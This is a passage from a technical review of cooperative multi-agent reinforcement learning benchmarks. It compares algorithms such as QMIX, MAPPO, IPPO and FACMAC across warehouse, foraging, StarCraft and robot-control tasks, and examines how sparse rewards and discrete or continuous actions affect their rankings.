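| QMIX | Actions | 4 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

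On Tiny 4p the worst of the successful algorithms scored 26.34 and the best of the others 1.16, so noise could not plausibly move an algorithm from one group to the other. The order within the successful group is less certain. MAPPO's lead over IPPO is clear with four robots but not statistically significant with two. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that four robots get stuck in the narrow aisles unless they learn to coordinate, which makes a centralised critic more useful, whereas two robots rarely block each other.

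Results on LBF are more mixed. On the 15x15 grid with four agents and three food items, IPPO scored 0.98 and QMIX 0.15. On the 8x8 grid, where two agents must load every item together, QMIX scored 0.96 and both PPO methods scored 1.00. When the agents could see only two squares in each direction, QMIX scored 1.00, MAPPO 0.85 and IPPO 0.78. On a 10x10 grid with the same limited view, QMIX again led, with 0.90 against 0.72 and 0.70, although it trailed when the agents saw the whole grid. QMIX reached these scores with a tenth of the steps the PPO methods used. Rewards in LBF are sparse on every grid, so sparse rewards alone don't put the PPO methods ahead. Food is much easier to find by accident on a small grid.

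### Is value decomposition to blame?

Papoudakis and colleagues concluded from their RWARE results that value decomposition needs "sufficiently dense rewards". But IQL, COMA and MADDPG also failed there, and none of them decomposes the team value. Like the two value decomposition methods, they learn a value for each action, which may be why all five failed.

COMA looks like the strongest evidence for this reading because it is on-policy and had the full 40 million steps, but it also did badly where rewards are dense. In the MPE task Speaker-Listener it scored −30.40 against −10.68 for MAPPO, and Papoudakis and colleagues attribute its problems to the high variance of its advantage estimates. MADDPG also scored poorly both on the SMAC maps, where rewards are dense, and in the grid worlds, where they suspect the cause is the approximation that adapts it to discrete actions.

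IQL is a better control because it was competitive on many dense tasks and had the best score of all nine algorithms on the SMAC map 3s_vs_5z. But its failure in RWARE doesn't establish that action values are the cause, because IQL also shares QMIX's short training budget, replay buffer and exploration method.

RWARE can't separate IQL from the decomposition methods because all three score near zero. The harder LBF tasks can, and there the three algorithms had the same 2 million steps:

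| LBF task | IQL | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x10-3p-3f | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.84 ± 0.08 | 0.84 ± 0.08 |
| 10x10-3p-3f, short sight | 0.86 ± 0.01 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.90 ± 0.01 |
| 15x15-3p-5f | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.04 |
| 15x15-4p-3f | 0.54 ± 0.18 | 0.38 ± 0.13 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
| 15x15-4p-5f | 0.22 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.04 | 0.25 ± 0.09 |

If value decomposition were the main obstacle, IQL should consistently pull ahead of VDN and QMIX as the grid grows, but it doesn't. It clearly beats QMIX on one large grid, but its lead over VDN there is within the noise, and VDN is ahead on another large grid. The three algorithms mostly decline together, so the cause is probably something they share. QMIX comes last on two of the three large grids, though, so its mixing network may add a difficulty that VDN's plain sum avoids.

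### The 2025 benchmark

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained eleven algorithms for 10 million steps each in LBF, 40 million in RWARE, and 40 or 100 million in Overcooked, depending on the kitchen. They included QMIX, QPLEX, MAPPO, MAA2C and COMA, but not IPPO, IQL or VDN. They also tested HAPPO, a MAPPO variant that updates the agents one after another, and MAT-DEC, which uses a transformer network. The remaining four algorithms add a bonus or a subgoal to encourage exploration. EOI builds on MAA2C and encourages agents to behave as individuals. CDS builds on QPLEX and encourages agents to differ while still sharing useful experience. EMC also builds on QPLEX and rewards curiosity, while MASER generates subgoals for QMIX.

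They did little tuning. QMIX, MAPPO, MAA2C and COMA ran with the default settings of the EPyMARL library, and the other algorithms ran with the settings their inventors recommend for hard tasks. They report that preliminary runs showed no significant differences between settings. The RWARE tasks were in hard mode, which halves the number of requested shelves. Scores are means over five seeds with 75 per cent confidence intervals, which are about half as wide as 95 per cent intervals would be. Cramped Room, in the last column, is the smallest of three Overcooked kitchens.

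| Algorithm | RWARE tiny-2ag-hard | RWARE tiny-4ag-hard | RWARE small-4ag-hard | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 2.91 ± 0.82 | 17.1 ± 5.31 | 4.14 ± 2.12 | 280.00 ± 0.00 |
| MAA2C | 2.25 ± 0.62 | 6.87 ± 7.12 | 1.38 ± 1.26 | 286.80 ± 9.34 |
| HAPPO | 1.46 ± 2.06 | 24.07 ± 0.71 | 9.69 ± 3.19 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| MAT-DEC | 6.00 ± 8.49 | 27.85 ± 19.71 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| COMA | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.20 ± 0.16 |
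| QMIX | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| QPLEX | 0.61 ± 0.45 | 11.73 ± 10.81 | 0.94 ± 0.63 | 86.67 ± 122.57 |
| CDS | 4.00 ± 2.30 | 27.37 ± 6.88 | 4.11 ± 0.32 | 186.67 ± 133.00 |
| EOI | 6.58 ± 3.92 | 12.09 ± 4.59 | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 280.00 ± 0.00 |
| EMC | 1.66 ± 0.30 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.05 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| MASER | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

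QMIX had ten times as many steps as in 2021 and still scored zero, so a short budget does not fully explain its failure. But QPLEX, which is also a value-decomposition method, reached 11.73 on tiny-4ag-hard, and CDS, which adds an exploration bonus to QPLEX, reached 27.37 against MAPPO's 17.1. These results count against the claim that decomposition needs dense rewards. They count equally against the idea that learning action values makes a method fail under sparse rewards, since QPLEX and CDS also learn them. The gap between QMIX and QPLEX is hard to interpret because one ran with library defaults and the other with settings meant for difficult tasks.

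Some of the reported spreads fit a standard deviation over three runs better than a 75 per cent interval over five. QPLEX's 86.67 ± 122.57 in Cramped Room is exactly the mean and standard deviation of three runs that score 260, 0 and 0, and MAT-DEC's 27.85 ± 19.71 is about what two runs near 42 and one at zero would give. Under either reading, spreads this wide suggest that some runs solved the task and others learned nothing, in which case the mean does not describe any actual run. The order of CDS, MAT-DEC, HAPPO and MAPPO on tiny-4ag-hard could therefore easily change with new seeds.

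LBF shows the same all-or-nothing behaviour. On an 8x8 grid with three agents, two items and a sight range of two squares, MAA2C scored 0.98, QMIX 0.94 and MAPPO 0.64. On an otherwise identical 9x9 grid, QMIX scored zero, while QPLEX (0.60 ± 0.49) and MAA2C (0.59 ± 0.38) apparently succeeded in some runs. On a 12x12 grid with two agents, QPLEX scored 0.98, QMIX 0.89, MAA2C 0.81 and MAPPO 0.77. On an 11x11 grid with three agents, only QMIX scored above zero, with 0.08 ± 0.19.

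The results change on grids of 20x20 and larger, with five to eight agents. MAA2C scored between 0.52 and 0.78 and MAPPO between 0.41 and 0.57, while QMIX and QPLEX never exceeded 0.06. All the algorithms had the same number of steps, so the actor-critic advantage on large grids doesn't depend on the tenfold step allowance. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute it to the number of agents, and say that value decomposition settles on poor policies as teams grow. However, their large LBF tasks have both more agents and more empty space than the small ones, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

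In Overcooked, where each soup is worth 20 points, MAPPO served 14 soups per episode in the Cramped Room kitchen. In Asymmetric Advantages, it scored 0.30 points after two and a half times as much training. MAA2C scored 487.80 there and QMIX scored 300 ± 300, so QMIX probably did well in about half of its runs and failed in the rest. In the third kitchen, Coordination Ring, no algorithm served soup regularly after 100 million steps.

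Papadopoulos and colleagues present their findings as a contradiction of the 2021 conclusion, which is indeed wrong as a general rule, since value decomposition can learn from sparse rewards. But QMIX with ordinary settings is still a poor choice when rewards are very rare. Across the three RWARE tasks and the three kitchens, it scored above 0.01 only in Asymmetric Advantages, where its score was erratic.

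### Exploration methods outside StarCraft

EMC and MASER did well on sparse versions of SMAC but mostly didn't help on tasks in the 2025 benchmark where rewards are rarer still. MASER scored at most 0.01 on all seven LBF tasks and at most 0.02 in RWARE. EMC reached 0.87 and 0.50 on two LBF tasks but at most 0.01 on the other five, and it took 19 days on average for a RWARE task that MAPPO finished in half a day. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the poor results to the way both methods use Q-values to decide what is worth exploring. When a team has hardly ever received a reward, its Q-values mean little, and so do bonuses or subgoals that depend on them.

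The tests also differ in how sparse their rewards are. In the sparse version of SMAC used in *FoX* (2023), one of the studies that compare against EMC, kills still earn points, a type of setting that *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) calls "semi-sparse". Even an unskilled team kills an enemy now and then, but an untrained team in RWARE may go many episodes without a delivery, which leaves EMC and MASER with no rewarded experience to learn from.

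EMC's poor showing is not the last word on it either. Zhao and colleagues, who added EMC and their own exploration bonus, COE, to the same QMIX network and tuned the settings on one task per environment, found that EMC beat plain QMIX on all four of their LBF tasks. The scores are averages over the whole of training, which makes them lower than final scores:

| LBF task | QMIX | QMIX with EMC | QMIX with COE |
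|---|---|---|---|
| 10x10-3p-3f | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 15x15-3p-5f | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 15x15-4p-3f | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 15x15-4p-5f | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

COE roughly doubled QMIX's average on the large grids. MAVEN, an older method that makes agents commit to a shared exploration plan, did worse than plain QMIX on all four tasks. In the StarCraft experiments in *Never Explore Repeatedly in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where the team received 100 points for a win and nothing otherwise, MAVEN did well on one map and no better than QMIX on the other two. Exploration methods can clearly improve QMIX's results under sparse rewards, but which one works depends on the task and the tuning.

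### The same task with two kinds of reward

SMAC and RWARE differ in their maps, observations, number of actions and much else besides the reward. Changing only the reward within the same task gives a cleaner comparison. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2021) did this on three SMAC maps, using SMAC's default reward for the dense version and its win-or-loss option for the sparse version.

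The experiments compare plain QMIX with two extensions. One adds a bonus for visiting rare states. The other, CMAE, chooses a rarely visited state as a goal for the whole team and trains separate exploration policies to reach it. CMAE starts by counting visits using only one or two features, such as a unit's position, and adds more later, because there are far too many complete states to count. The figures are percentages of battles won at the end of training, averaged over five seeds.

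| Map | Reward | QMIX | QMIX with count bonus | QMIX with CMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | Dense | 97.9 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| 3m | Sparse | 0.0 | 11.7 | 47.7 |
| 2m_vs_1z | Dense | 97.1 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| 2m_vs_1z | Sparse | 0.0 | 19.8 | 44.3 |
| 3s_vs_5z | Dense | 75.0 | 78.1 | 81.3 |
| 3s_vs_5z | Sparse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On 3m, a battle between two groups of three marines, QMIX went from winning almost every time to never winning when only the reward changed. This is the most direct evidence that reward density by itself can make an algorithm fail. The CMAE column also bears on the dispute about value decomposition, because CMAE uses QMIX, including its mixing network, and won nearly half of the battles on 3m with a reward that arrives only at the end. Its results varied widely between seeds (47.7 ± 35.1), but a method that could not decompose a sparse team reward at all would not win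 any battles.

Switching from dense to sparse rewards also widened the gaps between methods. With dense rewards, the three scores for 3m are within 1.4 points of one another, so testing only that version would suggest that the choice of method hardly matters. In one of the same study's grid tasks, two agents must push a heavy box to a wall. With dense rewards, ordinary Q-learning scored 1.58 and CMAE 1.38, a difference within the noise. When the agents were rewarded only for completing the task, Q-learning scored zero and CMAE solved it in every run.

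Reward density does not always change which algorithm ranks first. *LAGMA* (2024), another extension of QMIX, outperformed the algorithms it was compared with on SMAC under both dense and sparse rewards.

Liu and colleagues didn't include a PPO method, so their experiment doesn't show whether MAPPO or IPPO would have done better. In other studies, these algorithms mostly did badly on sparse StarCraft tasks. QMIX and MAPPO both failed in *Imagine, Initialize, and Explore* (2024), which rewarded the team only when one or all enemies fell. IPPO did not win a single battle on 3m, 2s3z or 6h_vs_8z in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025). In *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum* (2022), MAPPO learned nothing useful on a five-against-five SMACv2 battle with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss until the researchers gave it a curriculum,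 a planned sequence of training tasks.

PPO does not have the large advantage here that it has in RWARE. This is probably because agents in RWARE occasionally earn a reward by chance, and 40 million steps give an on-policy learner enough of these rewards to learn from. Beating the StarCraft AI by chance is much harder. The one encouraging result for PPO, from the 2025 goal-reaching study, is consistent with this. The PPO methods did better on sparse SMACv2 tasks than on the original maps, and MAPPO learned the best policy on average with five agents. The study's tentative explanation is that SMACv2's randomness makes agents explore more widely.

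None of these studies runs a proper reward-switching experiment on RWARE. The closest is *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), which gives a robot a bonus of 0.01 points when it first picks up a requested shelf, a hundredth of the reward for a delivery. The study also makes rewards more frequent by using RWARE's easy mode, in which there are twice as many requested shelves as robots (*Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration*, 2025). It trains both IPPO and its new method with the bonus, so it doesn't measure how much the bonus helped.

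### Newer results on RWARE and LBF

The 2021 ranking of MAPPO above IPPO in RWARE has not held up well. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) trained both algorithms for 40 million steps with five seeds, using EPyMARL's default settings without tuning them for the warehouse. In the small warehouse with four robots, IPPO made 2.71 deliveries per episode and MAPPO 0.12, compared with 19.78 and 27.00 on the equivalent task in 2021. IPPO's score fell about sevenfold and MAPPO's more than 200-fold. Both studies trained for the same number of steps with related software, so the lack of tuning is the likely explanation, although they may also have used different versions of the simulator.

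Cardei and colleagues also found that robots were blocked in 0.16 per cent of their attempts to move forward under MAPPO and 2.3 per cent under IPPO. MAPPO's lower rate is not good evidence that its robots had learned to handle traffic better, because they were delivering almost nothing.

Settings matter for QMIX too. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation* (Allman, Thang and colleagues, 2025) describes a student course project, so it is weak evidence, but one of its comparisons is suggestive. With default settings, QMIX learned nothing in RWARE in 2 million steps. The students then extended the period of random exploration from 50,000 steps to 5 million, raised the batch size from 32 to 256, enlarged the replay buffer and trained for 20 million steps. QMIX reached 3.25 in the smallest warehouse with two robots, where it had scored 0.14 in 2021. Because the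 students made all these changes together, the gain can't be attributed to any one of them, but the longer exploration period is a plausible cause. A RWARE episode lasts 500 steps, so 50,000 steps are only 100 episodes, and an untrained team may well make no deliveries in that time. If the QMIX that scored zero in the 2025 benchmark used the same default, it spent nearly all of its 40 million steps with very little random exploration.

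Allman and colleagues also report that QMIX beat IPPO by a factor of 8.5, but this claim deserves much less weight. Their best IPPO scored 0.38 on a task where Papoudakis and colleagues had measured 20.22, and it trained for 5 million steps while QMIX trained for 20 million. The most likely explanation is that they configured IPPO badly.

Recent results on cooperative LBF disagree in a similar way. *LOD* (2025), which extends MAPPO, reports low and widely fluctuating returns for both MAPPO and its extension. By contrast, Cardei and colleagues found that MAPPO, IPPO and IQL all scored between 0.98 and 0.99 on the 8x8 grid where two agents with short sight must load each item together. In 2021, IQL also solved this task, but MAPPO and IPPO reached only 0.85 and 0.78.

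Scores near 1 don't show how quickly a team finishes, because a team that collects all the food gets the same return whether it takes 10 steps or 40. Cardei and colleagues therefore also counted food items collected per step. On the short-sight task, IQL collected about 20 per cent more food per step than MAPPO and IPPO and had half as many failed loading attempts.

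## Discrete and continuous actions

Every task in the experiments above gives its agents a finite list of actions. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, an action is a set of forces on a robot's joints, and the standard versions of QMIX, IQL and VDN can't run there. The action space therefore determines which algorithms a ranking can include, and it may also change the order of those that remain.

### Why Q-learning needs a list of actions

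Q-learning has to find the highest-valued action both when an agent acts and when it computes a training target. Consider three agents with five actions each. They have $5^3 = 125$ joint actions, so a method with no special structure would have to compare 125 team values every time. QMIX looks at 15 values, five per agent. Suppose the agents' networks produce these:

| | Stay | Left | Right | Forward | Back |
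|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.2 | **1.1** | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Agent 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | **1.4** | 0.1 |
| Agent 3 | **0.8** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The highest-valued actions for agents 1, 2 and 3 are left, forward and stay, and no other joint action can have a higher team value than this combination. If we start from any of the other 124 joint actions and switch agent 1's action to left, agent 1's own value rises or stays the same, so the team value can't fall because QMIX's mixing is monotonic. The same is true when we then switch agent 2 to forward and agent 3 to stay, so the combination is at least as good as the joint action we started from.

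A batch of 32 episodes with 100 steps each requires 3,200 of these maximisations per update. With a finite list of actions, they take little compute, because one pass through an agent's network produces the values of all five of its actions.

When each agent can push one joint with any force between −1 and 1, a network can't have a separate output for each of the infinitely many forces, so it has to take the force as an input and return a single value. Finding the best force then requires searching a curve that may have several peaks. Peng and colleagues explain that earlier single-agent work either restricted the shape of the Q-function so that its peak was easy to find, which biases the estimates, or accepted an approximate maximum. Neither approach scales easily to the joint action of many agents.

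Monotonic mixing also works with continuous actions. The switching argument still holds when each agent's favourite action is the peak of a curve, so a continuous QMIX would need only one search per agent, but standard QMIX has no way to do that search.

Actor-critic methods don't have to search for the highest-valued action because a separate network chooses the actions. For continuous tasks, a PPO actor typically outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution for each joint, and the agent draws its force from that distribution. PPO's clipped objective needs only the probability density of the force the agent drew. MADDPG's actor outputs the forces directly.

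### What discretisation costs

The obvious way to use QMIX on a continuous task is to discretise it, which means allowing only a few chosen forces. If an agent controls $d$ joints and each joint has $k$ allowed levels, the agent has

$$k^d$$

actions. Three joints at 11 levels (−1, −0.8 and so on up to 1) give $11^3 = 1{,}331$. The number depends heavily on how the task divides the robot among the agents:

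| What one agent controls | 3 levels | 11 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 joint (half-cheetah, six agents) | 3 | 11 |
| 3 joints (half-cheetah, two agents) | 27 | 1,331 |
| 9 joints (humanoid, the larger of two agents) | 19,683 | 2,357,947,691 |

The half-cheetah has six joints in both of its rows. With 11 levels per joint, QMIX needs 66 values when six agents control the robot and 2,662 when two do. Splitting a robot among more agents therefore reduces the number of values that discretisation requires, although it makes coordination harder.

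A long list also slows exploration. With 1,331 actions and a 5 per cent chance of acting at random, an agent tries any particular non-preferred action about once in 27,000 steps. Because each action has its own output in the network, learning that a force of 0.2 works well on one joint transfers only partly to a force of 0.4. Using fewer levels reduces both problems but makes control less precise. With only −1, 0 and 1, an agent can't apply half force at any one step.

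### Which algorithms can take part

Bettini and colleagues list the action types that each of the nine algorithms in BenchMARL accepts. Three of these algorithms have not come up so far. MASAC and ISAC are multi-agent versions of soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that rewards the policy for staying random. The critic in MASAC uses information from all agents, while the critic in ISAC uses information from only one. IDDPG is MADDPG with an independent critic for each agent.

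| Algorithms | Type | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, IPPO | On-policy actor-critic | Yes | Yes |
| MASAC, ISAC | Off-policy actor-critic | Yes | Yes |
| MADDPG, IDDPG | Off-policy actor-critic | No | Yes |
| QMIX, VDN, IQL | Off-policy Q-learning | Yes | No |

Seven of the nine algorithms can run on SMACv2, which has only discrete actions, and six can run on SISL, a pair of cooperative tasks with continuous actions. Only four can run on both, so a ranking across the two environments either covers just those four or has gaps, which complicates any average.

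Software has had the same effect. Bettini and colleagues point out that PyMARL2 and EPyMARL, two popular libraries, support only environments with discrete actions. EPyMARL's popularity helps explain why so much of the evidence on QMIX and MAPPO comes from grid worlds and StarCraft.

Other comparisons show the same split. The results table in *MARLlib* (2022), another library, has columns for IQL, VDN and QMIX on StarCraft, but replaces them with MADDPG, HAPPO and others on Multi-Agent MuJoCo. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers four environments modelled on real systems: robot hands, quadcopters, traffic lights and a power grid. It tests MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO on all four because these algorithms support continuous control, which most of the environments require. QMIX could have run on the traffic environment, which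 has discrete actions.

*JaxMARL* (2023), a library of fast simulators, reports a clear advantage for PPO over Q-learning, averaged over SMAX (its own StarCraft-like environment), Overcooked and MPE. It also includes MABrax, a continuous robot-control environment, but reports results only for IPPO there. The average covers only tasks on which Q-learning can run, so it doesn't show how PPO and Q-learning methods compare when actions are continuous.

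### BenchMARL's experiment on VMAS

Some simulators, including VMAS, accept both discrete and continuous actions, so all nine algorithms can be compared together. Bettini and colleagues trained them on three VMAS tasks: Navigation, Balance and Sampling, in which robots move around a field to collect samples. They used three random seeds per task, or nine runs per algorithm, and trained the three Q-learning methods on discrete-action versions of the tasks.

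MASAC, MADDPG and MAPPO did best overall, and IQL, VDN and QMIX did worse than the actor-critic methods. Bettini and colleagues attribute the success of the top three to their centralised critics, which see information from all agents during training. They suggest that IQL, VDN and QMIX may have done worse because their actions were discretised, since steering several robots is naturally a continuous problem.

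The experiment can't confirm it because the Q-learning methods differed from the others in both their action space and how they learn. They have no actor and usually use epsilon-greedy exploration. Replay of old data is a less likely cause, because MADDPG and MASAC also learn from a replay buffer and were among the best.

Researchers could largely show whether discretisation caused QMIX's lower scores by training MAPPO, IPPO, MASAC and ISAC on the discretised tasks, with the same list of actions that QMIX had. These four algorithms accept both kinds of action, and testing them on the same three tasks with three seeds would take only 36 more runs. If their scores fell to about QMIX's level, discretisation would be the likely cause. If they scored as well as before, the weakness would lie in Q-learning itself or in its settings. If they lost only part of their lead, both factors would matter.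 The researchers should tune the four algorithms again for the discrete versions, since the settings used for continuous actions may not suit discrete ones.

Varying the number of levels would also help. If coarse actions are the problem, QMIX should improve as the number of levels increases, at least until there are too many actions to explore.

### Continuous algorithms on discrete tasks

MADDPG has the opposite problem. Its actor improves by following the slope of the critic's value with respect to the action, so the action has to be something that can change by a small amount. A warehouse robot can't turn left by 3 per cent more. The usual remedy is the Gumbel-Softmax approximation, which replaces the choice of a single action with a set of weights that add up to 1. If the actor gives action $k$ the probability $p_k$, its weight is

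$$x_k = \frac{\exp\big((\ln p_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ln p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where each $g_k$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is a temperature. With this kind of noise, action $k$ has the largest weight with probability exactly $p_k$, so picking the largest weight is a correct way to sample from the policy.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise is 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. At $\tau = 1$ the weights are 0.37, 0.54 and 0.09. At $\tau = 0.1$ they are 0.02, 0.98 and nearly 0. A low temperature brings the weights closer to a choice of a single action, but they then barely respond to small changes in the policy, except near the point where the choice flips.

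Peng and colleagues use a "straight-through" version. The agent takes the second action, and the smooth weights serve only to compute the slope. The slope is slightly wrong because it is computed for a blend of three actions that the agent never performed.

This approximation may partly explain MADDPG's poor scores in LBF and RWARE, as Papoudakis and colleagues suspect, but other methods have used it successfully. Peng and colleagues use it on SMAC with their algorithm, FACMAC, which they found competitive with QMIX and QPLEX on six maps and significantly better on four of them. MADDPG, with the same approximation, learned nothing useful on the two hardest of these maps. Its poor results in StarCraft therefore had another cause, probably its critic.

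HASAC, a relative of MASAC that updates the agents one after another, is a second example. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as an algorithm for continuous actions that uses Gumbel-Softmax to handle discrete ones. HASAC won at least 90 per cent of battles on seven of eight difficult SMAC maps. SMAC's default rewards are dense, however, so the approximation could still do more damage in LBF and RWARE, where an inaccurate gradient could waste the few rewards an actor receives.

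### Value decomposition with continuous actions

FACMAC combines MADDPG's way of choosing actions with QMIX's way of representing values. Each agent has an actor that outputs an action and a critic that estimates the action's value. A QMIX-style mixing network combines these values into a team value. MADDPG instead uses a single large critic, which becomes harder to train as the team grows.

FACMAC also changes how the actors learn. When MADDPG updates one agent, it takes the other agents' actions from the replay buffer, so it asks how agent 1 should change if its teammates keep doing what they did at some point in the past. FACMAC evaluates every agent's current policy and adjusts all of them together:

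$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \boldsymbol{\mu}\;\nabla_{\boldsymbol{\mu}}\, Q_{tot}\big(\mathbf{h}, \mu_1(h_1), \dots, \mu_n(h_n), s\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mu_i(h_i)$ is the action that agent $i$'s actor currently outputs, $\theta$ stands for the actors' weights and $J$ is the team's expected return.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game for two agents that each choose a number. The reward rises along a narrow path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and everywhere else a small penalty grows with distance from the origin. At the origin, an agent that moves alone leaves the path and loses reward, so the MADDPG update leaves both agents where they are. FACMAC's joint update moves them up the path together. In the experiment, MADDPG got stuck within 200,000 steps, while a version of MADDPG with the joint update reliably found the best policy.

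FACMAC's mixing doesn't have to be monotonic, because the actors choose the actions. Peng and colleagues tested a variant without the monotonic restriction on a version of Continuous Predator-Prey in which the team loses a point when a lone predator touches the prey. The unrestricted variant learned to catch the prey, while ordinary FACMAC and MADDPG learned nothing useful. On the harder SMAC maps, however, the unrestricted variant was significantly worse than ordinary FACMAC.

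To compare FACMAC with value-based methods on continuous tasks, Peng and colleagues had to build two, COVDN and COMIX. These are VDN and QMIX with the list of actions replaced by an approximate search called the cross-entropy method. For each agent, the search draws 64 random actions from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to the six with the highest values, and draws another 64. This takes 128 evaluations per agent at each step, while a short list of discrete actions needs a single pass through the network. Peng and colleagues present the two algorithms only as baselines.

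The FACMAC paper tests its methods on three Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks with seven seeds. Two agents control a humanoid in the running and standing-up tasks, and ten agents control a swimmer in the third, with two joints each. Agents could observe the positions of their own body parts but not those of other agents. FACMAC significantly outperformed MADDPG on all three tasks, with the largest gap on the swimmer. A version of FACMAC that adds up the agents' values, as VDN does, performed much worse on the running humanoid and the swimmer.

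COMIX performed about as well as FACMAC. Peng and colleagues infer that on these tasks, how an algorithm factorises the team value matters more than whether it uses an actor. QMIX's absence from continuous benchmarks therefore isn't evidence that its approach fails there, because value decomposition works once it has a way to search for the best action. The study includes no PPO method, so it doesn't show whether COMIX would rank above or below MAPPO.

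The results were similar on Continuous Predator-Prey, where rewards are sparse. With six and nine predators, FACMAC's agents learned to chase the prey, while MADDPG's mostly chased one another. COMIX again did about as well as FACMAC. Value decomposition can therefore also learn from sparse rewards when actions are continuous.

### When coarse actions are good enough

COMIX keeps the actions continuous. Another line of work suggests that a very crude list of actions is often sufficient. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, allowed each joint of a simulated robot only three forces: full force one way, full force the other way, or none. They then treated the joints as a team of cooperating agents and decomposed the value much as VDN does:

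$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} Q_j(s, a_j)$$

where $M$ is the number of joints. One of their robots, a dog, has 38. Listing every combination of three forces would take $3^{38}$ actions, or about $1.35 \times 10^{18}$, but the decomposed network, which they call DecQN, needs only $38 \times 3 = 114$ outputs. They also ran an ordinary Q-network that lists all the combinations. It did about as well on robots with few joints and ran out of memory on those with many.

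DecQN was competitive with D4PG and DMPO, two strong actor-critic methods for continuous control, across a range of tasks, and sometimes did better. Seyde and colleagues used ten seeds and the same settings on every task. DecQN did about as well with 21 levels per joint as with three. It was also competitive when learning from camera images, though it did somewhat worse on the humanoid.

Coarse actions can work because the effects of forces add up. A joint that needs half force can get full force at every other step, and over several steps its speed is nearly the same. Coarse actions can even help exploration, since a random sequence of full pushes moves a robot further than a random sequence of gentle ones.

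This is serious evidence against the idea that discretisation alone ruins Q-learning on continuous tasks. It also shows that a network can handle three joints at 11 levels each with 33 outputs instead of 1,331 if it decomposes each agent's value by joint.

The result may not carry over to Multi-Agent MuJoCo for two reasons. First, DecQN's joints are agents only in a formal sense, since each one receives the full state of the robot. Seyde and colleagues found that in a one-step version of the penalty game, DecQN often failed to coordinate when mistakes were heavily penalized. It succeeded in a longer version where actions changed the agents' velocities, because both agents could see these velocities and use them to match their choices. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, each agent saw only its own body parts, so it could not coordinate in this way.

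The second is that using full force can incur a large penalty. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on single robots, notes that coarse actions don't visibly hurt final performance as long as the reward doesn't penalize large actions. The rewards in Multi-Agent MuJoCo include such a penalty, and its size varies greatly between tasks. In the four-agent ant task, the penalty is half the sum of the squared forces. If all eight joints use full force, the team loses 4 points per step, or 4,000 over an episode of 1,000 steps. In the ten-agent swimmer, the team loses only about 2 points per episode when all 20 joints use full force. Three-level control could therefore do well on the swimmer and badly on the ant, and the difference would reflect how the designers wrote the reward more than how well the algorithm learns. *Growing Q-Networks* partly addresses this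 by starting with coarse actions and adding finer levels during training.

### Rankings on Multi-Agent MuJoCo and MABrax

MABrax recreates several Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks in a faster physics simulator. The physics differ slightly, and *JaxMARL* warns that scores from the two are not directly comparable. It recommends only MABrax for testing cooperative methods with continuous actions, because the library had no other difficult environment of that kind.

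The most useful recent ranking comes from *Sable* (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2025). Sable is an on-policy algorithm that uses the PPO objective and a network with a long memory. The paper compares it with MAT, a transformer method, and with MAPPO, IPPO, MASAC and HASAC. Every algorithm had 20 million steps, ten seeds, and 40 rounds of automatic tuning on each task. The table shows the average return of the best policy found during training. The last column gives the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half) of scores rescaled to between 0 and 1 on each task.

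| Algorithm | Hopper, 3 agents | Half-cheetah, 6 agents | Walker, 2 agents | Ant, 4 agents | Humanoid, 2 agents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAC | 2,253 | 3,312 | 2,637 | 4,751 | 6,302 | 0.82 |
| HASAC | 2,460 | 3,740 | 2,310 | 5,069 | 4,983 | 0.80 |
| MAPPO | 1,934 | 2,913 | 2,483 | 3,307 | 515 | 0.60 |
| Sable | 2,053 | 2,718 | 1,051 | 3,186 | 3,450 | 0.56 |
| IPPO | 1,609 | 2,784 | 1,086 | 4,367 | 513 | 0.50 |
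| MAT | 1,901 | 2,710 | 1,177 | 2,429 | 397 | 0.45 |

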